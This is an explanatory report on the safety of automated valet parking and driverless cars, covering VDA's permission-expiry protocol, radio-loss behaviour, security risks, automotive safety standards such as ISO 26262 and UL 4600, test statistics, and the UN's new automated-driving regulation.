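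### One second from sensing to braking

The car must begin to brake less than a second after the garage's sensors last checked the scene. VDA chose this limit to match or beat an experienced, attentive human driver, and divides that second as follows.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The garage senses the scene and works out a permission | 650 ms |
| The permission reaches the car by radio | 30 ms |
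| The car processes it and can start to brake | 200 ms |
| Time left in which the car may drive | 120 ms |
| Total | 1,000 ms |

The 650 milliseconds include 100 for uncertainty about the car's clock. If an obstacle appears while the radio works, the garage can send a permission that forbids movement. The clock doesn't matter in that case, so the reaction takes 550 + 30 + 200 = 780 milliseconds, or up to 880 if the obstacle appears just after a measurement. (VDA prints the lower figure as 770, apparently an addition error.) At 10 km/h the car stops within 3.7 to 3.9 m. In the earlier Summon example, an alert owner with half a second of delay needed 6.2 m to stop the car.

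If the radio fails at the moment the obstacle appears, the garage can no longer forbid anything, and the car keeps going until its last permission runs out. The expiry time follows from

expiry = car's estimated time now − age of the sensor reading + 1 second

VDA's printed formula adds the age of the reading instead of subtracting it, which contradicts the definitions next to it. A garage that followed the printed formula and used its full time budget would send permissions that expire about 1.5 seconds in the future. Each car checks the expiry time itself and rejects any permission that expires more than one second ahead. The cars would therefore not drive at all, and an engineer would notice the mistake on the first day of testing.

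### How far the car travels after the last message

When the last permission arrives, the sensor reading behind it is already 550 + 30 = 580 milliseconds old. That leaves at most 420 milliseconds before the car has to brake. At 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) it covers 1.17 m in that time. VDA's guideline for the braking distance is 1.49 m, of which the car travels 0.69 m while the brakes build up force. The total is

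distance = 2.78 × 0.42 + 1.49 ≈ 2.7 m

An annex to VDA's protocol gets the same 2.7 m from a slightly different calculation, in working out how long a path segment must be for an emergency stop.

For a person in the garage, the distance the car has travelled since the sensors last checked the path matters more, because the last permission to drive does not account for anyone who stepped out after that check. The table gives both distances.

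| Speed | After the last permission arrives | After the sensors last checked the path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.7 m | 4.3 m |
| 5 km/h | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 km/h | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |

If the garage takes less time than its budget allows, the last permission arrives earlier and the car drives further after receiving it. The distances in the right-hand column stay the same because the one second always starts at the sensor reading.

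These distances assume a level floor with good grip. If a slippery floor halves the braking force, a car at 10 km/h needs another 0.8 m to stop. VDA requires the garage to account for this, for instance by lowering the maximum speed in the permission.

### Ten seconds to reconnect

Suppose that the radio fails completely while a car is driving at 10 km/h. VDA's rules then lead to roughly this sequence.

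| Time since the last permission arrived | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | The car brakes as hard as it can, because its permission is running out |
| 1.2 s | The car stands still |
| 4 to 5 s | After five seconds without a heartbeat, the car closes its connections, turns on its warning lights and tries to reconnect |
| 10.4 s | Ten seconds after the permission expired, the car aborts the trip |

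If the connection and the permissions return within those ten seconds, the car turns its warning lights off and drives on. A gap of a fraction of a second may cause only a jolt, because the car releases the brakes as soon as it has a valid permission again. VDA isn't entirely consistent on whether a car may resume by itself after an emergency stop. Its own detailed rules allow this, but a general rule that it takes from the ISO standard requires human interaction first.

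After an abort, the car secures itself against rolling, disconnects and shuts down with its warning lights still on. When the radio link returns, the garage has to start a new trip rather than continue the old one. If that fails, a member of staff has to drive the car away or have it towed. Owners may not want strangers driving their cars, so the garage has to settle this with them beforehand or arrange another way to move the car.

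Unlike the one-second limit, VDA's ten-second limit is meant to ensure that a car never leaves the building while it is still in the mode that lets a garage drive it. Aborting at ten seconds does little to prevent a collision in the garage, because the car has already been standing still for about nine seconds.

### Safe, but not always available

This protocol can be safe over an unreliable radio link because the car needs a fresh message to keep moving but can stop without one. If messages are lost, delayed or repeated, the car runs out of valid permissions and brakes. A radio fault therefore doesn't make the car move when it should stop, but it does cause unnecessary stops, which reduce the system's availability (whether it works when people need it).

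The drawback is that a bad connection can make the system useless. When every stage uses its full time allowance, a permission lets the car drive for only 120 milliseconds, and the next one is due after 100. A single lost message therefore triggers the brakes for about 80 milliseconds. The garage sends 1,800 permissions during a three-minute trip, so if the radio loses 1% of them at random, the car brakes needlessly about 18 times.

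With a faster garage, the car brakes much less often. If the garage needs 450 milliseconds instead of 650, each permission lasts for 320 milliseconds of driving, and the car brakes only if three permissions in a row are lost. At the same loss rate, this happens on about one trip in 560. But radio losses often come in bursts, for example when a car moves from one Wi-Fi transmitter to the next, and a gap of half a second stops the car with either garage. VDA requires cars on Wi-Fi to support fast switching between transmitters, prefers them to switch while stationary, and lets the garage choose when they switch.

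If permissions lasted longer, a car could keep driving through longer gaps in the radio link, but at 10 km/h every extra second adds 2.8 m to the distance it travels after the last sensor check. Driving more slowly could offset this. With a two-second limit instead of one, a car at 5 km/h would travel 3.4 m after the last check, less than the 4.3 m at 10 km/h under the present rule. VDA does not allow this trade-off, since its one-second limit applies at every speed.

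There seem to be no published measurements of message loss or needless stops from a working garage. The wireless link to the remote-controlled test vehicle discussed under Summon had a one-way delay of about 100 milliseconds, over three times VDA's budget of 30. With such a link and the other budgets fully used, each permission would let the car drive for only 50 milliseconds. The car would brake in every cycle, so a garage needs either a better link or a much faster computer.

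Operators should have figures on how often cars stop because a permission expired. VDA requires the car and the garage to record their messages, and the car reports the reason for such a stop, so anyone with the records could count these stops per thousand trips. VDA suggests keeping the records for at least a week after the owner gets the car back. That is long enough to investigate most dents, but perhaps not one the owner notices two weeks later.

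A failed server or transmitter can also stop many cars at once, a common-cause failure like the one suspected in Wuhan. Cars that are already parked can't drive back to their owners either. At an airport, people returning from a flight would have to wait for staff to fetch their cars one by one.

However, stopping is much less dangerous in a garage than on an elevated ring road. The cars are empty, and other traffic is slow enough to stop behind them, so standing still is a safe state in most cases. The main exception is an emergency such as a fire, when a stopped car could block an escape route. VDA suggests that an operator might use remote assistance to clear escape routes before stopping the cars, but this works only if the power and the radio link are still working.

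### What an expiring permission cannot prevent

The permission protects against a missing message but not a wrong one. If the garage fails to detect a child in front of the car, it keeps sending valid permissions, and the car follows them. A type 2 car does not need its own obstacle sensors, and although some cars will have parking sensors, the protocol does not depend on them.

VDA tries to prevent this by setting requirements for the building. The garage's sensors must cover the whole driving area without blind spots, and the garage must keep a moving car at least 1 m from any person in its path. Even with full coverage, the system may not recognise a chain or rope as an obstacle, so VDA advises against using one to close off an area.

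Some collisions may be unavoidable even if detection works. If a child runs out from between two parked cars 3 m ahead, a car at 10 km/h needs at least 3.7 m to stop and hits the child at almost full speed. At 5 km/h it needs less than 2 m and stops in time. The garage can therefore protect people by allowing only low speeds near places where someone could be hidden. VDA accepts that the system may not avoid a collision if a person appears too late for a human driver to stop.

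An emergency button on the wall is a useful backup for problems that develop more slowly. VDA requires at least one such device, and the cars must stop within three seconds of someone pressing it. A car at 10 km/h could travel about 7.5 m in that time, so the button would not save a child right in front of the car.

Keeping people out of the driving area is a stronger protection. The standard allows garages to do this with gates and barriers, but then other drivers cannot use the same floor. The garage may also use weaker obstacle detection there, so anyone who climbs over a barrier has less protection than in a mixed garage.

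**A wrong clock** could make a permission last too long. If the garage's estimate of the car's time is half a second ahead, a permission that should have 0.42 seconds left on arrival appears to have 0.92. This passes the car's one-second check, and the car travels another 1.4 m if the radio fails. In this case, the check catches only errors of more than about 0.6 seconds.

If the car's clock froze just as the radio failed, the last permission would never expire. The car should still stop at the end of its path segment, probably within about 6 m, provided that the ordinary driving software works. Two unrelated faults should very rarely occur at once, and VDA assigns the clock one of the car industry's formal risk classes to keep such coincidences rare. A shared cause, such as an electrical fault that affects both the clock and the radio, would be more worrying.

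**A compromised server** is harder to defend against. Encryption keeps outsiders from forging permissions, but an attacker who controls the garage's server can send valid ones. The checksums don't help either, because they are meant to catch accidental damage and messages for the wrong car. The attacker could drive a car at somebody, or drive several cars into the exit.

The car itself still enforces a few limits. It must abort the trip if it exceeds 2.8 m/s, just over 10 km/h, or if someone pulls a door handle. It also never accepts permission to drive for more than the next second. Cutting the power to the garage's Wi-Fi should therefore stop every car that depends on it within a few metres, even if the attacker has disabled the emergency buttons. Cars on a mobile network would have to be cut off another way.

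VDA also requires carmakers and garage operators to warn each other about security breaches and to share the results of test attacks on request. Each car must have its own cryptographic keys for its internal messages, so that breaking into one car does not give access to the others. But a garage's server communicates with all the cars it guides, so separate keys would not contain an attack on the server. The second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Automated valet parking systems (AVPS)* covers security only for type 3, so it does not address this risk for a garage like Stuttgart's.

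### Other standards for moving empty cars

The same technique can move cars around a factory or vehicle depot, which engineers call automated vehicle marshalling. Two newer standards cover both marshalling and parking.

In May 2024, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI published *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM); Release 2* (2024), which has much in common with VDA's protocol. It includes driving permissions with an expiry time, a maximum speed and curvature limits, as well as clock synchronisation and identification by flashing lights. As in VDA's protocol, a car can follow either a path or a timed series of control commands.

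ETSI adds a counter that lets the receiver notice missing or repeated messages. In VDA's protocol, an old permission is harmless because it expires, but the expiry time doesn't show how many messages were lost. ETSI's path messages also include how much of the path is clear, so the garage can send a long path and release it in sections, as a railway signaller does with track.

In the United States, SAE's J3292, *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026), followed on 13 April 2026. It covers Level 4 driving by remote control at controlled speeds, on private sites with digital boundaries and sensors in the infrastructure. It defines a reference design, performance requirements and messages for several kinds of wireless link. VDA's protocol, by contrast, was written for garages and works over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

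A factory is an easier place for this technology than a public garage. The operator can train everyone on the site, keep children out and use only a few known car models. If a car stops, the operator can restart it without an owner waiting. A good safety record in factories would therefore be only weak evidence of safety in public garages, though it could show how reliable the radio link and the clocks are.

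A car built for one standard may be unable to park in a garage built for another, even if the two standards use similar messages. Even within VDA's protocol, the car and the garage must agree on a version before the car moves. When a safety rule changes between versions, VDA also changes one of the numbers that go into the checksums, so messages from a mismatched version fail the check. A car with outdated software then stays at the drop-off point, and its owner has to park it by hand.

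## How technical standards define and test robustness

VDA could set a one-second limit in its parking protocol because garages are small, cars move slowly in them, and the operator controls the sensors. Standards for public roads have to cover far more situations and contain few such limits. Companies use these standards mainly to organise how they look for dangers, reduce them and collect evidence. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

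Five standards matter most for a driverless car. The table shows what each covers, using the example of a car that enters a junction on a red light.

| Standard | Subject | In the example | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault turns "red" into "green" | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without any fault | Low sun hides the light from a working camera | First, 2022 |
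| ISO/PAS 8800 | Trained (AI) components | The training pictures included too few horizontal lights | First, December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | The argument that the whole vehicle is safe | Evidence that the car rarely enters on red | Third, March 2023 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and operation at Levels 3 and 4 | Plans for finding and correcting violations after launch | First, April 2025 |

### Faults and risk classes: ISO 26262

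ISO 26262 covers hardware or software that does not work as its designers intended, for example because a programming error makes the car follow the traffic light from the previous junction. It does not cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft of one part of the next edition.

Engineers rate each hazard on three scales, regardless of its cause. Severity (S0 to S3) is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability runs from C0, where drivers can generally prevent the harm, to C3, where preventing it is difficult or impossible. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest.

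*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a simple way to find the class by adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL, so the company's ordinary quality control is enough.

Running a red light plausibly rates S3 for severity, because a side-on crash can kill, and E4 for exposure, because cars meet red lights on almost every drive. These two ratings add up to 7, so the class depends on the third, which rates how easily the driver could prevent a crash.

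| Who can prevent the harm | Controllability | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of drivers | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| 90% to 99% of drivers | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Fewer than 90%, or there is no driver | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

In the earlier example of a Tesla restarting at a red light, the driver had about 1.9 seconds to start braking. If 95% of drivers can react in time, the hazard is ASIL C. If the car pulls away faster and only 80% can, it is ASIL D. The class depends on an estimate of how drivers react, which NHTSA also wants to know from Tesla.

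A higher ASIL requires more thorough design, analysis and testing. ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures (ten per billion hours for ASIL D), but none for software errors. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain that there is no broadly accepted statistical measure of software reliability, so standards prescribe methods that worked in past projects. Their paper describes how BMW developed and validated its Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams.

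BMW's framework adds the missing number by working backwards from a risk budget:

allowed failures per encounter = injuries allowed per hour / (encounters per hour × chance of a crash × chance of injury)

In an illustrative example, a driverless car encounters a vehicle stopped partly in its lane once every 50 hours. It always crashes if it does not react, and one crash in ten is fatal. To stay within a limit of one fatal crash per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most five of every ten million encounters. Under ISO 26262, the same hazard is rated only ASIL B, and this rating does not show how strict that requirement is.

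The same formula works for red lights. In an invented example, a car meets ten red lights an hour, one violation in 50 leads to a crash, and one crash in ten seriously injures someone. If the limit is one such crash per 50 million hours, the car may run one red light in a million. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, at an average of 15 mph, would have about 170 crashes with a serious injury or death from all causes in 50 million hours, so the red-light limit is strict but not unreasonable.

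### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the driver's timely reactions. From Level 3 upwards, the rating generally rises to C3 because the person in the car may be unable to intervene. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for cars without a crew. If every hazard is rated C3, the rating no longer distinguishes a car with a good backup system from one with none.

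*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring predictability and transferability instead. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the car's movements. Transferability is whether the car can hand over to its backup and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault causes harm. Transferability has four classes, from T0 (the backup takes over seamlessly) to T3 (no workable backup).

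They also compare the class claimed for a design with the class that tests support in a particular place. Suppose engineers claim T1 because a car with a failed camera can pull over. On a road with no free space at the kerb, it can only stop in its lane, which may be T2. If the gap is one class, the company must qualify its claim, collect more evidence or avoid such roads. If the gap is two or more, the claim is invalid there unless the company changes the design or the operational design domain. The Wuhan robotaxis that stopped in fast lanes would have been rated T2 or T3 that evening, regardless of the class claimed for Baidu's design.

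This proposal, partly from the driverless truck developer Torc Robotics, does not set the thresholds between classes. The next edition of ISO 26262 is being prepared, but it is unclear whether it will change controllability. Drafts of Part 8 and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) went out for a vote on 14 October 2026. The ballot on Part 8 lasts 12 weeks, until early January.

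### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

Low sun behind a traffic light can blind a camera that is working properly. ISO 21448 defines the camera's weakness as a functional insufficiency and the sun as a triggering condition. Koopman and Widen note that the specification can also be insufficient. For example, if it omits the rule that a car must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights, software that stops and then drives on, as it would at a stop sign, still meets the specification.

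The standard divides driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The light is clearly visible and the car stops | Low sun hides the light, and the developers know it can |
| **Unknown** | The car correctly reads an unusual signal that nobody has tested | A reflection that nobody has thought of makes a red light look green |

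Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. They look for unknown hazards through test drives, simulation and analysis. For a known hazard such as low sun, they can add a second source of information, make the car slow down, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. Excluding it works only if the car can detect that the sun is too low and respond safely, because there is no driver to decide.

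A team can estimate how often new hazards will turn up, even though nobody can list them in advance. Suppose it logs every kind of misreading over 100,000 approaches to traffic lights, and 20 kinds occur exactly once. A standard estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance of a new kind on the next approach at about 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. The estimate does not show how dangerous the new kind will be.

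At Level 2, developers can often avoid the hardest part of this work. In a lane-keeping system, for example, Werling and colleagues note that a sudden, violent turn of the wheel would overpower the driver. Engineers therefore limit the steering force, and the limiter needs no cameras. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain. No such simple limiter exists for red lights, because a device that stops the car from entering a junction on red must first recognise the red light. A Level 2 system that drives through junctions therefore relies heavily on its driver.

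For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a target for the whole vehicle into targets for its parts. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

### Trained components: ISO/PAS 8800

A neural network learns to recognise a red traffic light from training data, which older standards hardly cover, rather than from explicit code. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Developers use the three standards together, though some systems do not need all of them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, but notes that a system with complex sensors also needs ISO 21448.

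A team might start by requiring, for example, that the network recognise a red light at least 50 m from the stop line, by day, at night and in rain. That is slightly more than the distance needed for the gentle stop from 50 km/h in the earlier amber example. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the sources for such requirements include weaknesses that emerge on the road, so the list of requirements should grow after launch.

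ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets from safety analysis through design and checking to maintenance. The analysis should reveal which gaps in the images could lead to a false go. Amber lights are an obvious candidate because they were rare and often mislabelled in the experiments described earlier.

The team then trains the network and tests it in simulation and physically. The test pictures must be separate from the training pictures. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the test data, because even indirect knowledge of it can influence the design.

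After launch, the company collects data from the road, periodically reviews its safety argument and retrains the network if necessary. A retrained network has to go through validation and approval again before it is installed in the cars.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, though ISO offers it as a reference where no other guidance exists. In a garage that guides empty cars, the camera software is therefore outside the standard's scope, even when that software decides whether a car may move.

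ISO is working on a replacement. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), which will define the terms for a series of full standards. A separate report on how to measure AI safety in vehicles has been in preparation since June, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

### Testing robustness and proving it

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define the robustness of an AI system as its ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No camera can do that in thick fog, so engineers who apply the definition have to specify the circumstances and the required level, for example "at most one missed red light in 1,000 in moderate rain".

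The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. A 2021 technical report gives an overview of the methods, and a 2023 standard covers mathematical proof. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) lists five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation to new situations and a lack of explainability. According to the paper, the 24029 report covers only robustness, and ISO 26262 covers none of the five.

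Engineers can test an AI model's robustness by trying many altered images, as in the experiments with artificial rain and fog, or prove it by calculating that no alteration within stated bounds can change the model's output.

A toy classifier makes the difference clear. It measures the redness *R* and greenness *G* of a light, each from 0 to 1, and reports red if this score is above zero:

score = 0.8*R* − 0.6*G* − 0.1

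A light with *R* = 0.9 and *G* = 0.3 scores 0.44. If glare can shift each measurement by up to 0.2 in either direction, the worst case lowers *R* and raises *G* by 0.2. The score then falls by 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.28, to 0.16, so the light is still classified as red. This one calculation covers every possible shift within the bounds.

If the shift can be as large as 0.32, the lowest score is −0.008, so some combinations make the classifier miss the red light. Only about one in 6,000 possible combinations does this, so a tester who tries 1,000 at random has an 85% chance of finding none and might conclude that the classifier is robust.

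Proofs of robustness have limits. A real network has millions of connected calculations, so a practical method may fail to prove something that is true. A proof also covers only alterations that have been expressed mathematically. A small change to each pixel is easy to describe this way, but a dirty lens with the sun behind the traffic light is much harder. Finally, the proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same for pictures close to a particular original. If the network misread the original, it will misread those pictures in the same way.

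For these reasons, proof can support the case for a traffic-light detector but cannot replace testing on the road.

### Three million clean approaches

How much testing would show that a car enters on red less than once per million approaches? Suppose the true chance of a violation is *p* on each approach, and the approaches are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, a tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

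(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a car makes *n* approaches without a violation, its true violation rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one per million therefore takes about three million approaches without a violation, and more if any violations occur.

| Violations during the test | Upper limit on the rate | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
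| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |

The test can also fail cars that are better than required. A car with a true rate of one violation per three million approaches, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of completing three million approaches without a violation. A car ten times better than required has a 74% chance.

BMW's framework gives a more favorable figure because it uses a different statistic. Werling and colleagues estimate the failure rate as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives about 0.5 per million after two million trials without a failure. This estimate is an average over the rates compatible with the data. The 95% upper limit after the same trials is 1.5 per million, and lowering it to 0.5 would take six million trials without a failure.

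How long it takes to record three million red-light approaches depends on the size of the fleet. If a car meets one red light per mile, Waymo's fleet, which drives over four million miles a week, would need less than a week. A newcomer with 20 cars, each driving as much as a Waymo car, would need just over two years. A company would therefore need a large fleet on the road to show that the fleet is safe enough to be there, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap".

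### Why three million may not be enough

The calculation assumes that someone notices every violation. A car that mistakes a red light for green would not normally record an error, and the Austin school district found most of Waymo's school bus violations only by checking its own cameras. If a company notices only half of its violations, it needs six million approaches with no recorded violations.

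It also assumes independence. Suppose the three million approaches consist of 1,000 passes through each of 3,000 junctions. If a fault depends on the layout of a junction, as the cluster of Tesla incidents in Joppa suggests, the 1,000th pass adds little to the 999th. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (passes per junction − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if passes through the same junction are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With a correlation of just 0.01, three million approaches provide as much evidence as about 273,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from one to 11 per million. With a correlation of 1, they provide as much evidence as 3,000 independent approaches, one for each junction, and the limit is one per 1,000.

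Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If the sun is low behind the light on one approach in 1,000, three million approaches include only 3,000 with low sun. If the car never enters on red, that record shows only that it does so less than once per 1,000 approaches in low sun. A rate near that limit could be compatible with the overall target but would still endanger people crossing a street that faces the sunset.

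Software updates weaken the evidence further, because clean approaches are evidence only about the software version that drove them, as Waymo's faulty August 2025 release showed. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count to zero. A large fleet could rebuild it in a week, but a small fleet that updates its software every month could never rebuild it before the next update.

Some test evidence remains valid after a software change. If engineers change only the map software of a staged system, their tests of the light detector still apply. Retraining an end-to-end network can change its response to any picture, which leaves much less of the old evidence valid. Developers can replay recorded approaches through the new version, but this may miss new mistakes even though it catches old ones that have returned.

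### Proving the parts instead of the whole

BMW avoids the approval trap by testing parts of the system separately and combining the results. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 trials, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, which gives estimated failure rates of about 1, 2 and 3 per 1,000 under the formula above. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the pedestrian about 11 times per million. Testing the whole system at once would take roughly 100,000 trials without a failure to give the same estimate.

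This vote does not help at a red light, because the camera is the only sensor that can read it. A car could instead go only when both its camera and a radio message from the traffic light indicate green. If each wrongly indicates green at fewer than one in 1,000 red lights, and the errors are independent, both will do so at fewer than one in a million. Testing the camera and the radio link to that level then takes only about 3,000 error-free trials each.

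The safety of combining a camera reading with a radio message depends on their errors being independent. Suppose that once in 100,000 approaches, a map error makes the car apply both to the wrong lane. That alone causes ten violations per million approaches, ten times the target of one per million. A test of 3,000 approaches would miss this error 97% of the time. Engineers have to look for such shared causes by analysing the design, since a short test will rarely reveal them.

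Under ISO 26262, engineers may lower the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of a redundant part only if that part could meet the original safety requirement alone. No single sensor can do that, so BMW had to develop each of its redundant sensors to the original ASIL.

### The safety case: UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one structured argument. It is the core of UL 4600, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as unlike a traditional UL standard. The third edition added driverless trucks. Part of the argument for a car that must not enter on a red light might look like this.

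| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises red in time to stop | Test results for each kind of weather and time of day | Few tests in low sun |
| It applies the right light to its lane | Checks of the map and drives through complex junctions | A change to the lanes since the map was made |
| It does not restart while the light is red | Long waits at real lights and tests with injected errors | A retrained network |
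| The company learns of any violation | People review a random sample of recordings | Software that searches for violations with the same faulty detector |

UL 4600 gives developers long lists of points to consider so that they do not overlook difficult issues. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Koopman, the main author of the standard's original version, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means a low rate of losses, not zero.

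Unlike ISO 26262, UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as losses, not only injuries to people. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of all hazards, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. This matters because small risks add up. A car with 170 hazards, each with the risk budget used above for red lights, would have as many serious crashes as human drivers.

Even UL 4600's wider definition does not cover every case in which a stopped car does harm. Koopman and Widen point out that a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash may delay an ambulance, and that existing standards mainly address other kinds of loss.

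ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), comes closer to addressing that problem because it covers running a service as well as designing the car. It replaced a 2020 technical report and includes on-road monitoring, control of software changes and crash handling, with examples of instructions for first responders and of how to organise a robotaxi service. Waymo struggled in these areas during the San Francisco blackout.

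ISO exempts any system that was in operation or under development before it published the document in April 2025. This exemption covers most systems now on the road. Work on a revision started in December 2025, according to ISO (2025).

### Process or pass mark?

The main criticism of these standards is that they prescribe how to work but seldom how well the system must perform. ISO/PAS 8800 states that detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk are "not possible", given the range of uses and the speed of change. ISO/TS 5083 lists a numerical risk limit only among its example solutions. Koopman and Widen note that under UL 4600, the people who write the safety case define what "safe" means. One company could set its limit at one red-light violation per million approaches and another at one per 10,000, and both could follow every standard in the table.

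BMW set its own limit: people should suffer fewer injuries with the system on than with human drivers, at each level of severity and with a safety margin. This is a real pass/fail criterion, but a car can do well on average and still repeatedly break a particular rule, as Waymo's cars did with school buses.

Defenders of the present approach can reply that companies would optimise for a fixed target and neglect whatever it leaves out. If a regulator counted only red-light violations, a developer could make the car stop whenever it was slightly unsure. One model that Zou and colleagues tested rarely went when it should have stopped, but it stopped in about half of the cases where it should have gone. It would do well on the regulator's measure but block traffic at junctions. Developers could game a public set of test junctions just as easily by tuning their software to those junctions.

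This is a good argument against a single narrow mark, but not against numerical limits in general. A regulator could limit false go and false stop together, set separate limits for night and low sun, and keep the test junctions secret. Hazards that no test covers would still need a safety case.

The limits would also have to be ones that a company can show it meets. Showing fewer than one violation per 10,000 approaches takes 30,000 approaches without a violation, which a new company with 20 cars could complete before launch in little more than a week. The limit of one per million could apply later, once the fleet has driven far enough, provided that outsiders can check how the company counts violations.

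## What the law requires when a car is unsure or loses its connection

Technical standards mostly let companies decide how safe a car must be. A law can set that level itself, or require someone outside the company to check the company's decision before the car goes on the road. It can also specify what a car must do at a red light, when it cannot continue, and when it loses contact with remote staff.

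Europe and Japan use type approval, which means a government authority must examine and approve a new model before the manufacturer may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards and the regulator checks later. Permits to run a robotaxi service are separate and usually come from a state or a city.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks before use |
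|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Voted through, not yet in force | A national approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | A national approval authority |
| US federal standards | In force, but none covers automated driving | The manufacturer |
| California's rules | In force | Two state agencies, through permits |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, taking effect in stages | The government, which also licenses operators |
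| China's mandatory standard | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | For now, mainly cities, through permits |

### The UN regulation is not yet in force

UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems in cars, vans, lorries and buses, while the earlier No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the new rules on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

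The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries that belong to the United Nations' 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals object. After the vote, the United Nations (2026) notified these countries on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. A country can also accept the regulation but put off applying it.

The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. For them, the UN adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a different treaty. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in that treaty should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot. The text does not bind companies in a country until that country adopts it.

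Under both texts, a car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but neither gives a numerical threshold. Under the draft guidance on the regulation, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, so two companies could set different limits, as they can under the technical standards.

The regulation addresses both false go and false stop. The system must comply with traffic laws, including those on red lights, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Paragraph 6.1.2.3 deals with unreasonable disruption of traffic. A car may still slow for a light or wait to turn across traffic, even if others have to adjust their speed, according to UN working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A robotaxi that blocks a dark junction for 12 minutes while it waits for an assistant would probably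 breach this paragraph, but it is harder to tell whether one that blocks it for 30 seconds would.

### What an approval authority examines

A manufacturer has to submit a safety case and show that it has a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. The approval authority reviews both. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these two elements, and on reports from cars in use, than on strict pass/fail tests.

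The assessor still tests the car, and can choose scenarios based on the safety case and run them in simulation, on a track or on the road. These scenarios can fall inside the car's operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. Under proposed guidance, if the car is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer should analyse the cause and, where the system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem.

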